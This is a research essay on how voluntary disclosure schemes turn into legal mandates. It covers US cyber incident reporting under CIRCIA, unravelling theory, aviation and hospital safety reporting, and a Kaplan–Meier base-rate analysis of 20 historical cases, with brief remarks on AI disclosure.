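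Congress wanted one reporting duty across all 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and health care. President Joe Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on 15 March 2022. Organisations it covers will have to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The Act exempts these reports from freedom of information requests. CISA will be able to subpoena organisations that do not report. By one estimate, about 316,000 organisations would have to comply under the 2024 draft of the implementing rule (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

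None of this applies until CISA issues a final rule, because Congress left the agency to define exactly who must report and what, as Paul, Weiss' *CISA Issues Highly Anticipated, Far-Reaching Rules for Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) explains. The Act gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register in April 2024, about three weeks late. CISA then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and later targets of May and September 2026.

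Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope, less work and a closer fit with other federal reporting rules. About 72,000 of the organisations are defence contractors that already report incidents to the Department of Defense. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) also attributes the delay to a shutdown of CISA's parent department. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, when Mascellino reported that CISA was encouraging organisations to report voluntarily in the meantime.

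### From statute to working duty

The start dates in this table mark the start of voluntary disclosure less clearly than those for company accounts or drug safety. The SEC's 2011 guidance partly described duties that companies already had, and the sharing centres of 1998 mainly passed warnings between companies, with government as one of several partners.

| Who had to notify whom | Scheme began | Law or rule adopted | Duty began | Lag to enactment | Lag to duty |
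|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses, to affected Californians | none | 2002 | 2003 | not measurable | not measurable |
| Most US listed companies, to investors | 2011 | 2023 | 2023 | 12 years | 12 years |
| Smaller US listed companies, to investors | 2011 | 2023 | 2024 | 12 years | 13 years |
| Critical US pipelines, to government | 1998 | 2021 | 2021 | 23 years | 23 years |
| US banks, to their regulators | 1998 | 2021 | 2022 | 23 years | 24 years |
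| Other critical US infrastructure, to government | 1998 | 2022, not yet in effect | none by early December 2026 | 24 years, if the rule takes effect | at least 28 years |

California's SB 1386 began to bind businesses nine months after the governor signed it, and the SEC's rule took less than five months. CIRCIA still did not bind anyone by early December 2026, more than four years and eight months after it became law. The difference is mostly due to how much legislators left to be decided later. SB 1386 defined personal information, a breach and an acceptable notice in a few pages, so businesses could start work from the text, even though some of it was vague. Congress set CIRCIA's 72-hour and 24-hour limits but left the hardest questions, who must report and which incidents count, to an agency that then had to reargue them with every affected industry.

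White House reviews normally last up to 90 days, and a major federal rule usually takes effect at least 60 days after publication. Even if CISA had published the rule on 11 November 2026, reporting would not have become mandatory before January 2027.

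## Why do some voluntary regimes become law while others never do?

In the four histories, disclosure often became compulsory after a harm that the public could see, and in cases where officials could use a company's own files to check whether it had reported everything. It stayed voluntary longest where the information was in people's heads, such as a doctor's suspicion of a side effect. Economists and political scientists have proposed other explanations, some of which imply that a good voluntary scheme makes a law less likely.

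### Would firms disclose everything without a law?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published an argument, now known as unravelling, that makes many disclosure laws look unnecessary. As Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) explain in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, buyers treat all silent firms alike, so the best silent firm always has a reason to disclose.

Suppose three firms sell products worth $90, $60 and $30. A buyer knows the three values but not which firm has which, and each firm can prove its product's value at no cost. If all three stay silent, the buyer will pay the average, $60, for any of them. The best firm therefore proves its value and gets $90. The buyer now knows that the other two products are worth $60 and $30, and offers $45 for either. The middle firm can gain $15 by disclosing, so it does. The buyer can then infer that the remaining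 product is worth $30, so all three values become known without a law requiring disclosure.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) say that disclosure must cost nothing, and that the firm must always have the information and market participants must know that it does. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds that anti-fraud law must be strong enough to keep disclosures truthful.

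Small changes to the example's assumptions can change the result. If proof costs $20, the best firm still discloses, because it gains $30. The middle firm would gain only $15, so it stays silent, and the buyer cannot tell it from the worst firm.

Suppose proof is free again, but the buyer meets only one of the firms, without knowing which, and there is an even chance that this firm has never tested its product. Silence could then mean bad results or no results. If the two better firms disclose whenever they have results, a silent firm's product is worth $52.50 on average. Half the time the buyer meets a firm with no results, whose product is worth $60 on average, and one time in six the buyer meets the worst firm hiding its results. The worst firm therefore gets $22.50 more by hiding its results than by publishing them. A firm might also decide not to run the test, so that nobody can ask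 for the results.

The truthfulness of disclosures is a particular problem for AI. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is extremely hard to check a developer's description of its training data by examining only the finished model. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews economists' many explanations for why unravelling fails. Jin and colleagues describe one in which a firm keeps quiet about good results this year because, if it disclosed them, it would have to explain its silence in a bad year.

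Jin and colleagues removed all these obstacles in a laboratory, and unravelling still failed. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, only a sender with a 1 would stay silent, and receivers would treat silence as a 1. Participants played 45 rounds, swapping roles at random, but senders kept hiding low numbers and receivers kept guessing too high. Receivers did better when the researchers told them how often senders had disclosed each number, but telling them the average of the disclosed numbers made no difference.

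If unravelling explains why some regimes stay voluntary, almost everyone should disclose in the regimes that last. The histories mostly contradict this. American doctors have reported side effects voluntarily since 1954, but most still go unreported. Cosmetics reporting stayed voluntary for about half a century, while companies withheld thousands of complaints. Firms have also spent a lot of money fighting disclosure laws, which would be odd if the good ones were about to disclose anyway.

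The best evidence for unravelling is British quarterly reporting. Only about 10% of listed companies stopped reporting quarterly after the government dropped the requirement in 2014. But by then investors had received seven years of compulsory reports, so they knew what to expect and could notice when a company stopped.

### Voluntary deals under the threat of a law

A second explanation starts from what firms fear. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a polluter that negotiates with a regulator while a law is possible but not certain. They published a journal version, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, in 1998. In its simplest form, a firm accepts a voluntary deal if

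cost of the deal < probability of a mandate × cost of the mandate.

If a mandate would cost a firm $10 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the firm should accept any deal that costs less than $3 million. If the chance rises to 80%, the limit rises to $8 million. Stronger threats therefore produce stricter voluntary schemes. With a single firm, Segerson and Miceli find that some deal always leaves both the firm and the regulator better off. With several firms, each would prefer to let the others prevent the law, which makes a deal less likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) finds that some firms have an incentive to join even though others free-ride.

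Firms may also act before anyone negotiates with them. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that campaigning for a law takes consumers time and money, so an industry can prevent a campaign by improving just enough that consumers no longer find one worthwhile. Using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, they found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat grew. Membership is an imperfect measure because it may also reflect concern about pollution among a factory's neighbours and staff, who can put pressure on a firm without any law.

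Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that government-sponsored voluntary schemes may be weak tools, used when political opposition rules out a tax. In *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, Mazurek counted 42 voluntary environmental initiatives that the EPA and trade associations had developed at the federal level since 1988.

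California's voluntary emissions registry was stricter than the US federal one, but it led to a mandate within six years, while the federal registry took 15. If strict voluntary schemes forestalled laws, California's should have stayed voluntary longer. Politicians who wanted a law may have set up a stricter registry in the first place, so the comparison is confounded, but it gives no support to the idea that strictness keeps a law away. The loose federal registry also looks a lot like Lyon's weak tool.

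Successful forestalling is hard to observe because a bill that nobody proposes leaves no record. Comparing similar industries under the same legislature would give better evidence, by showing whether those with strict schemes faced fewer bills. The threat model is easier to challenge, since evidence that firms often accepted costly schemes when no law was in prospect would weaken it. The New York Stock Exchange's listing agreements of about 1900 may be one such case. Federal law was decades away, and companies signed because investors paid more for listed shares.

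### What a disaster can do

Disclosure laws are hard to pass because the costs fall on a few companies, which have a strong reason to lobby against them, while the benefits are spread thinly over millions of people, who mostly don't lobby. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studied 15 American disclosure policies and found that crises usually overcame this obstacle by drawing public attention to an issue that lobbyists had dominated. Political scientists call such crises focusing events. Examples include the 1929 stock market crash, the thalidomide disaster and the Colonial Pipeline attack.

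Toxic pollution is another example. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people and injured more than 100,000. Less than two years later, Congress required American manufacturers to report how much of each listed chemical every factory released into the air, water or land. *Eighteen Major Cases*, an appendix to the same book, mentions no organised voluntary scheme before this law, so, as with California's breach law, there is no lag to measure. But unions and community groups had campaigned for a decade for a right to know about chemical hazards, and Congress could attach the requirement to a larger bill on chemical accidents that it was already working on.

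The law was passed in haste, and it had weaknesses as a result. Manufacturers persuaded Congress to limit the list of chemicals and the number of firms that had to report. Companies could also estimate their releases and change their estimation methods without notice. By the late 1990s supporters credited the law with cutting toxic releases by nearly half, but that figure rests partly on the companies' own estimates.

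Local politicians can move much faster. On 16 November 1997 a Los Angeles television station began broadcasting hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. One month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, and the rule took effect a month after that.

Starting with a law and looking back for a disaster can make disasters seem more important than they are. Congress passed no law after the chloramphenicol deaths of the early 1950s, and no general breach law after Equifax. Other mandates, including California's 2006 emissions law and Britain's 2013 rule, came without any single disaster. A fair test would list every major harm in a field, whether or not a law followed, and compare the two years after each one with quieter years. If laws were no more common in the years after a major harm, disasters would not explain why some voluntary regimes become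 law.

Whether a voluntary regime becomes law may depend partly on whether a bill is already pending when a disaster happens. Legislators already had Kefauver's drug bill before them when thalidomide became news, and Peace's privacy bill when the Californian data-centre break-in did. There was no such bill in the case of chloramphenicol. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that forecasters should watch pending bills as well as disasters.

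### When companies start to want a rule

Companies sometimes support mandatory disclosure. A firm that already publishes may want its rivals to face the same burden, especially if it compares well with them. In 2002 Coca-Cola announced that it would count executives' stock options as an expense, which lowered its reported profits but appealed to investors who had stopped trusting company accounts. Other companies followed, and Fung and colleagues argue that this split among companies helped the SEC require full disclosure of executive pay in 2006.

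Most of Fung and colleagues' examples, however, concern expanding an existing law. Large food companies wanted nutrition labelling to cover exempt sectors, and firms that had cut their toxic releases pushed successfully for more industries to report. Los Angeles restaurant associations opposed hygiene grades at first, then fought some restaurants' attempts to get exemptions. Fung and colleagues explain that firms generally benefit from disclosure only after they have accepted it and built their business around it. Support from leading firms therefore better explains why a mandate expands than why it begins.

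Even when leading firms have a reason to support wider rules, their influence is limited. From 1934, companies on American stock exchanges had a reason to want their unlisted rivals to file reports too, but Congress took 30 years to require it. If leading firms routinely opposed wider rules as strongly as their rivals did, that would count against the whole explanation.

Conflicting state laws can also lead companies to support a federal mandate. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration resisted a broad federal rule requiring employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals, so unions lobbied the states instead. New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Illinois and others passed their own laws. Industry groups then supported a uniform federal standard, which the workplace safety regulator adopted in 1983. The standard covered only manufacturers and overrode some stronger state laws. Unions and consumer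 groups objected, and by 1987 the courts had extended it to every industry in which workers might be exposed.

Food companies supported the federal nutrition labelling law of 1990 for much the same reason, and because they hoped to sell more healthy products. They also got a law that exempted nearly half of what consumers spent on food.

Data breaches are a counterexample, since fifty different state laws have not produced a general federal one. Conflicting state laws do seem to create demand for a federal rule, but getting one usually means accepting preemption, the overriding of state law, which privacy groups opposed in the case of data breaches. The explanation would be weaker if industries facing many state laws still opposed any federal one.

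The same interests help decide what happens after a law passes. Fung and colleagues expect disclosure to improve where organised groups use the information and some of the reporting firms benefit from it. Company accounts have both kinds of support, but the financial reports of American trade unions have had neither. Congress required the union reports in 1959 after hearings on corruption, but union leaders resented the duty, and few unions had internal groups that could press for better information. The law barely changed for four decades, and until 2000 a member who wanted a report had to visit a government office or pay by the page for a posted copy, which often ran to more than 100 pages.

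Graham's *Disclosure Dilemmas*, an essay on the AI companies' July 2023 pledges to the White House, warns that disclosure rules can take years or decades to make products safer. Toxic-release reporting shows that progress can also reverse. The Clinton administration extended it to more chemicals and industries, but in 2006 the George W. Bush administration proposed excusing nearly 4,000 companies from detailed reports.

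### Does a ready-made standard help?

Legislators can save time by copying a voluntary standard that companies already use. Britain made climate-risk reports compulsory for some companies within four years of the voluntary recommendations from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, covers 16 sectors that had no agreed template, and it still has no final rule.

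But having a template does not create the political will to legislate. The New York Stock Exchange's recommendation was 39 years old when Congress required listed companies to file reports. The SEC's climate rule had well-known models to draw on but never took effect. California's breach law and the toxic-release law passed quickly with no voluntary scheme to copy. Templates probably do more to shorten the time between a decision to legislate and a duty in force than to shorten the wait for that decision. This claim would be wrong if laws that borrowed a standard took as long to write and put into force as those that didn't.

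### Why pilots report voluntarily

The United States has deliberately kept one large reporting scheme voluntary for 50 years. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington when its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

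The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, started a reporting programme in May 1975. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the FAA soon recognised that pilots would not report their mistakes to the body that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

The protection for people who report is generous but has limits, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

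- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days.

NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original report after analysing it. The FAA may not seek the identity of anyone involved, and NASA may not release it.

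Reports rose from about 400 a month at first to 8,841 a month in 2023, and NASA had received more than 2.3 million by April 2026. Some of that growth must come from more flights and online forms. The reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, as NASA acknowledges, so they cannot show whether flying is becoming safer. They are useful for finding hazards and learning why people made mistakes.

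Confidentiality works well here because a near miss often leaves no evidence. If a pilot misreads a chart, notices in time and lands safely, nobody else may ever know. A legal duty to report would be almost impossible to enforce, and the threat of punishment would give the pilot a reason to keep quiet. Doctors who suspect a side effect are in a similar position.

Voluntary reporting can also supplement a mandate. The FAA's immunity for people who report voluntarily excludes accidents, and NASA describes the voluntary system as a complement to mandatory reporting. The same division could suit AI. An inspector could check a developer's logs and test results, much as one checks a drug company's complaint files, but an engineer may know about a near miss that no log recorded.

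The case for immunity would weaken if a compulsory scheme with penalties produced near-miss reports as numerous and frank as those from a scheme with immunity. Sweden's experience with doctors gives little reason to expect that, though it is evidence from a different profession.

### Why hospitals got only half of a plan

American hospitals show that confidentiality is not enough. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an adviser to the US government, estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year. It recommended a mandatory system, in which hospitals would publicly disclose errors that caused death or serious injury, and a voluntary one, in which staff could report lesser errors and near misses in confidence. President Clinton supported national action, and within weeks half of Americans had heard of the report.

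Disputes then arose over the details. The main associations of doctors and hospitals opposed publishing figures for each hospital and wanted to keep error reports out of lawsuits, while trial lawyers wanted as little of that secrecy as possible. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created only the voluntary, confidential half of the plan. Hospitals can share reports with patient safety organisations under legal privilege and confidentiality, as described in *Patient Safety Organizations Program* from AHRQ, the federal agency that oversees these organisations.

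HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations*, a 2019 review by the US health department's inspector general, found that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. But it also found that 31 of the 74 organisations could not contribute to the national database because they did not use the standard reporting format. Lessons from one hospital could therefore stay among the hospitals working with the same organisation, the problem aviation had set out to fix after 1974. In 2025, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* concluded that the programme had fallen short nationally. It reported that some hospitals were reluctant to share data because they were still unsure whether the law would protect it.

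Pilots send their reports to one neutral body under rules that fit on a page, while hospitals have dozens of recipients and a legal privilege they don't fully trust. That difference probably matters more than whether reporting is voluntary, because mandatory reporting has not worked well in hospitals either. HHS OIG found that hospitals reported far fewer patient harm events than federal and state officials expected.

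## What base rate do these histories give?

About one voluntary regime in ten became law within five years of its start, three in ten within ten years, and half within 20 years. Forecasters use a *base rate* like this, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases, as a starting point. These figures come from only 20 cases, and other defensible ways of counting put the five-year rate between 5% and about 30%.

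### The cases

The table collects the cases from the four histories and adds the pilots' reporting scheme. A plus sign marks a censored case, whose lag is only a minimum. A dash means the histories record no reversal.

The main estimate uses the first 20 rows, which are sorted by lag. Each voluntary scheme appears there once for each jurisdiction and kind of reporter (companies, health professionals or pilots), and counts as mandatory from the first law that required roughly the same disclosures. The last ten rows cover later groups of reporters, a looser duty and a wider audience under the same schemes.

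| Regime | Jurisdiction | Reporter | Start | Law | Duty | Later reversal | Years to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate risk | Britain | Premium-listed companies | 2017 | 2020 | 2021 | – | 3 |
| Drug side effects | Britain | Drug companies | 1964 | 1968 | 1971 | – | 4 |
| Site emissions | California | Industrial facilities | 2000 | 2006 | 2009 | – | 6 |
| Drug side effects | US | Makers of approved drugs | 1954 | 1962 | 1963 | – | 8 |
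| Vaccine reactions | US | Doctors | about 1978 | 1986 | 1988 | – | 8 |
| Climate risk | California | Large companies | 2017 | 2023 | none | Court blocked it | 9+ |
| Drug side effects | Sweden | Doctors | 1965 | 1975 | 1975 | – | 10 |
| Company emissions | Britain | Quoted companies | 2002 | 2013 | 2013 | – | 11 |
| Cyber incidents, to investors | US | Most listed companies | 2011 | 2023 | 2023 | – | 12 |
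| Site emissions | US | Industrial facilities | 1992 | 2007 | 2010 | EPA proposed repeal in 2025 | 15 |
| Company emissions | EU | Large listed companies | 2002 | 2022 | 2024 | EU narrowed it in 2026 | 20 |
| Company emissions | California | Large companies | 2002 | 2023 | 2026 | Court blocked Scope 3 | 21 |
| Cyber incidents, to government | US | Critical pipelines | 1998 | 2021 | 2021 | – | 23 |
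| Company emissions | US | Listed companies | 2002 | 2024 | none | SEC suspended it | 24+ |
| Accounts | US | Listed companies | 1895 | 1934 | 1935 | – | 39 |
| Accounts, to shareholders | Britain | Registered companies | 1856 | 1900 | 1901 | – | 44 |
| Cosmetic side effects | US | Cosmetics companies | about 1973 | 2022 | 2023 | – | 49 |
| Aviation near misses | US | Pilots | 1976 | none | none | – | 50+ |
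| Drug side effects | Britain | Doctors | 1964 | none | none | – | 62+ |
| Drug side effects | US | Doctors | 1954 | none | none | – | 72+ |
| Climate risk | Britain | Other large companies | 2017 | 2022 | 2022 | – | 5 |
| General environmental statement | EU | Large listed companies | 2002 | 2014 | 2017 | – | 12 |
| Cyber incidents, to investors | US | Smaller listed companies | 2011 | 2023 | 2024 | – | 12 |
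| Company emissions | Britain | Large unlisted companies | 2002 | 2018 | 2019 | – | 16 |
| Cyber incidents, to regulators | US | Banks | 1998 | 2021 | 2022 | – | 23 |
| Company emissions | EU | Companies exempted before reporting | 2002 | 2022 | none | EU dropped them | 24+ |
| Cyber incidents, to government | US | Other critical infrastructure | 1998 | 2022 | none yet | – | 28+ |
| Accounts, on public file | Britain | Public companies | 1856 | 1907 | 1908 | – | 51 |
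| Drug side effects | US | Makers of many non-prescription drugs | 1954 | 2006 | 2007 | – | 52 |
| Accounts | US | Large unlisted companies | 1895 | 1964 | 1965 | – | 69 |

California's data breach law and the American toxic-release law have no rows, because no organised voluntary scheme came before them.

Legislators or regulators adopted a requirement in 27 of the 30 rows. Of those requirements, 23 took effect, three did not, and the infrastructure rule is pending. All three failures are among the 13 requirements adopted since 2020, while all 14 older ones took effect. Forecasters therefore have more reason now than in 1990 to be careful about assuming that an adopted requirement will take effect.

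### Why the unfinished cases matter

Of the 20 schemes in the first 20 rows, 15 became mandatory, after a median of 12 years. That is too low a forecast for a new scheme because it leaves out the five that are still voluntary, three of which have been voluntary for at least 50 years. Treating all five as if they had become mandatory in 2026 would also be wrong.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive. They use *survival analysis*, which counts each case for as long as anyone observed it. The scheme behind California's blocked climate-risk law, for instance, is nine years old. The analysis counts it up to year nine and then drops it, because nobody has observed its later years yet.

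The usual calculation is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, named after two American statisticians who published it in 1958. Here "survival" means staying voluntary, and the estimated share of schemes still voluntary after *t* years is

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every conversion year up to t,

where *d* is the number of schemes that converted in that year and *n* is the number still voluntary, and still in the count, just before.

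All 20 schemes are voluntary until year 3, when one converts, leaving 19/20, or 95%, still voluntary. One of the remaining 19 converts in year 4, which lowers the share to 95% × 18/19, or 90%. By year 8, 17 schemes are still voluntary, and two of them convert that year, leaving 75%. The Californian case then drops out, so 14 schemes remain at year 10 instead of 15. One of them converts, which lowers the share to 75% × 13/14, or about 70%.

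| Year | Still voluntary (n) | Converted (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 19/20 | 95% |
| 4 | 19 | 1 | 18/19 | 90% |
| 6 | 18 | 1 | 17/18 | 85% |
| 8 | 17 | 2 | 15/17 | 75% |
| 10 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 70% |
| 11 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 64% |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 59% |
| 15 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 54% |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 48% |
| 21 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 43% |
| 23 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 38% |
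| 39 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 31% |
| 44 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 25% |
| 49 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 19% |

The share of schemes still voluntary falls below half in year 20, so the median lag is 20 years rather than 12. The share stays at 19% after year 49, but only three schemes are left by then, too few to conclude that a fifth of all schemes stay voluntary forever.

The method assumes that a scheme that drops out at a given age would have behaved like those of the same age that stay in. That is doubtful here. California's legislature did pass the climate-risk law, so that scheme was probably closer to becoming mandatory than most.

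### What if the chance were the same every year?

A simpler estimate uses a single *hazard rate*, the chance that a scheme still voluntary at the start of a year converts during it. The 15 schemes that converted spent a combined 273 years as voluntary, and the other five have spent 217 so far. Fifteen conversions in 490 years is 3.1% a year. At that rate, 14% of schemes would convert within five years (1 − 0.9694^5). The Kaplan–Meier estimate for the same period is 10%.

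The two differ because the conversion rate changed as schemes aged. It was 2.1% a year in the first five years (two conversions in 97 scheme-years), 4.4% from year 6 to year 25 (ten in 227), and 1.8% after that (three in 166). A single average rate overestimates conversions in the early years and underestimates them in the middle ones.

This disagreement deserves little weight because it amounts to less than one case. One more early conversion would have raised the Kaplan–Meier figure from 10% to 15%. The late fall in the conversion rate also doesn't show that individual schemes become harder to convert as they age, because the easy cases convert first and schemes for doctors and pilots make up a growing share of the rest.

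A forecast for an existing scheme should start from the scheme's current age, though. Among schemes still voluntary after five years, 23% became mandatory in the next five, as the share still voluntary fell from 90% to 70%.

### How much can 20 cases show?

With two conversions in 20 histories, the 95% confidence interval for the true five-year rate is about 1% to 32%. The interval is 15% to 56% for the ten-year rate and roughly 8 to 44 years for the median time to conversion.

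Even those intervals are too narrow, because they treat the cases as independent. Four of the 20 rows start with the same CDP questionnaire to companies in 2002. Thalidomide influenced both American and British drug law, and legislators in several places copied the same climate templates. The effective number of cases is therefore smaller than 20, but its exact value is unknown.

Leaving out each of the four fields in turn roughly tests whether any one of them drives the result. The share becoming mandatory within five years then varies only from 8% to 11%, and the median time from 15 years (without company accounts) to 23 (without climate).

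Chance also affects individual rows. The SEC proposed its cyber rule on 9 March 2022 (SEC 2023) and its climate rule the same month, but only the cyber rule took effect. If the courts and the 2024 election had gone differently, the table might list climate disclosure as a conversion after 22 years instead of a censored case.

### Other ways of counting

| Version | Cases | Converted within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median, years |
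|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 20 | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Earliest plausible start dates | 20 | 10% | 30% | 21 |
| Latest plausible start dates | 20 | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Lag to duty instead of law | 20 | 5% | 31% | 22 |
| Every row of the table | 30 | 10% | 23% | 21 |
| Companies only | 15 | 13% | 27% | 20 |
| Without the three slowest conversions | 17 | 12% | 36% | 15 |
| Schemes begun since 1990 | 10 | 10% | 20% | 15 |

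The choice of start dates makes little difference to the base rate, because most of the changes between the early and late versions affect schemes that took decades anyway. The early version starts American accounts with the stock exchange's refused request of 1866, company emissions with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol of 2001, climate risk with the creation of the task force in 2015, and pilots' reports with the FAA's own programme of 1975. The late version uses 1994 for the federal emissions registry, 1999 for cyber information sharing and 2010 for the SEC's climate guidance. It also moves American accounts to 1899, when the exchange compelled listed companies to file annual reports, according to the SEC Historical Society.

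Decisions about what counts as law can matter more. If the exchange's 1899 requirement counted as a conversion, the lag for American accounts would be four years instead of 39, and the five-year figure would rise to 15%.

British doctors present a similar problem, but it affects the result less. In 2013 the General Medical Council, which licenses them, issued guidance that made reporting side effects a professional obligation, as MDDUS reported in *Reporting adverse drug reactions* (2013). A doctor who ignores such guidance may have to answer to the council. But health professionals still have no legal obligation to report, according to the government's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, so the case stays censored. Counting the guidance as a mandate would give a lag of 49 years and change neither the five-year figure nor the median.

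Dropping the slowest conversions shortens the median to 15 years. The only good reason to drop them is to see how much they affect the median, because excluding cases for being slow biases the estimate downward.

A better argument for leaving out the oldest schemes is that in 1895 the United States had no securities regulator, and few federal agencies of any kind could write a reporting rule. Today an agency can often act under existing powers, and it can copy another country's template. But companies now have large lobbying operations and a good record of stopping rules in court. The ten schemes begun since 1990 have a shorter median wait, 15 years, but only one became mandatory within five years and only two within ten. Modern schemes seem to avoid the very long waits but to be no more likely to become mandatory in their early years.

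### The years after a disaster

The histories mention 14 sudden harms or scandals after which a legislature or regulator might have imposed a reporting duty. In seven of them, one did so within two years:

- thalidomide, in the United States
- the Bhopal gas leak
- the Los Angeles restaurant footage
- the break-in at California's data centre
- the ChoicePoint letters, in about 22 other states
- the Colonial Pipeline attack
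- the collapse of the energy trader Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law less than eight months after Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Corporate Finances to Reduce Risks to Investors*. Among other things, the Act required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. It tightened disclosure rules that were already mandatory rather than making voluntary disclosure mandatory.

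In the other seven cases, a new duty took longer or never came. These cases are the 1929 crash, chloramphenicol, thalidomide in Britain, the 1974 air crash near Dulles, the ephedra diet pills, the WEN hair products and the Equifax breach.

Half within two years is a very high rate, since only 6% of schemes would convert in that time at the average hazard of 3.1% a year. But the list is badly biased. Most of these harms are in the histories because somebody passed a law about them, and crises that changed nothing seldom get in. The Transparency Policy Project's account has the same bias. It pairs crisis after crisis with a reform, including new disclosures by brokers after 160 firms failed and new accounting controls after the bribery scandals of the 1970s.

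If the histories missed another 14 harms that led to no duty, the rate would be seven in 28, or 25%, which is still about four times the average. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but a disaster is probably a reason to raise the estimate. Several of the seven quick laws had no voluntary scheme before them, so the figure measures how fast legislators act after a harm, which isn't quite the same as how fast they make a voluntary scheme mandatory.

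### Which schemes are missing?

These cases were not chosen at random. The four fields are well documented because they ended in important laws, and the pilots' scheme is included because it is a famous example of one that stayed voluntary. The table contains 12 American federal laws and rules from nine decades, whereas *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, a study of American disclosure policy, counted 133 federal transparency rules in only ten years, almost a quarter of them about finance.

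Some of the missing cases were quick. From 2005 American companies could volunteer to file their accounts with machine-readable labels on each figure, and the SEC's *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009) made the format compulsory after four years. Hardly anyone outside accounting remembers this change, which was easy because companies already had to publish the figures and only the format was new. Adding it would raise the share of cases that became mandatory within five years to three in 21, or 14%.

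By contrast, counting forgotten schemes that never became law would lower the rate, and there are probably more of these. A trade association might launch a template that a few members use, and after some years the web page disappears. If the table had missed ten schemes that each ran for at least ten years without converting, the five-year share would be two in 30, or 7%. With 20 such schemes it would be 5%. A voluntary scheme that ends without becoming law is also hard to classify, because it can no longer convert but did not survive as a voluntary scheme either. The histories contain no clear example, which suggests that the sample is missing some.

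### A check against 37 countries

Krueger and colleagues cover a larger sample of 65 countries. For each, they list the year of the first voluntary guideline they found on environmental, social and governance (ESG) disclosure, and the year disclosure became mandatory, where these exist. They found voluntary guidelines in 37 countries. By 2020, when the sample ends, 16 of the 37 had made disclosure mandatory, between one and 14 years after the first guideline, and 21 had not.

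The 16 conversions alone have a median lag of four years. The Kaplan–Meier estimate for all 37 countries gives a median of eight years, with 32% converting within five, about three times the rate in the histories.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. In Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, a stock exchange issued the mandate, which does not count as a conversion under the table's rules. Treating those four as still voluntary in 2020 lowers the five-year share to 18% and raises the median to 13 years.

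The dates also bias the lags downward. Greece, Italy and Portugal all have guidelines dated 2002, the first year of the sample, so their schemes may be older than recorded. Krueger and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 to list each country's voluntary guidelines, then checked the answers against two databases and searched the web to settle differences. This is a sensible way to cover 65 countries, but it is more likely to find a guideline that later became law than one that everybody ignored.

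These cases aren't independent either. Six of the 16 conversions happened in EU members in 2016, largely because of one European directive. Leaving out all six raises the five-year share from 32% to 36%, so they aren't why the rate is high. It is more likely high because many of these guidelines came from governments or exchanges that were already considering a mandate, whereas the American exchange in 1895 had no such plan.

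For another 22 countries on the list, Krueger and colleagues found no voluntary guideline before the mandate. Like California with data breaches, these countries seem to have skipped the voluntary stage, so no calculation of lags can include them.

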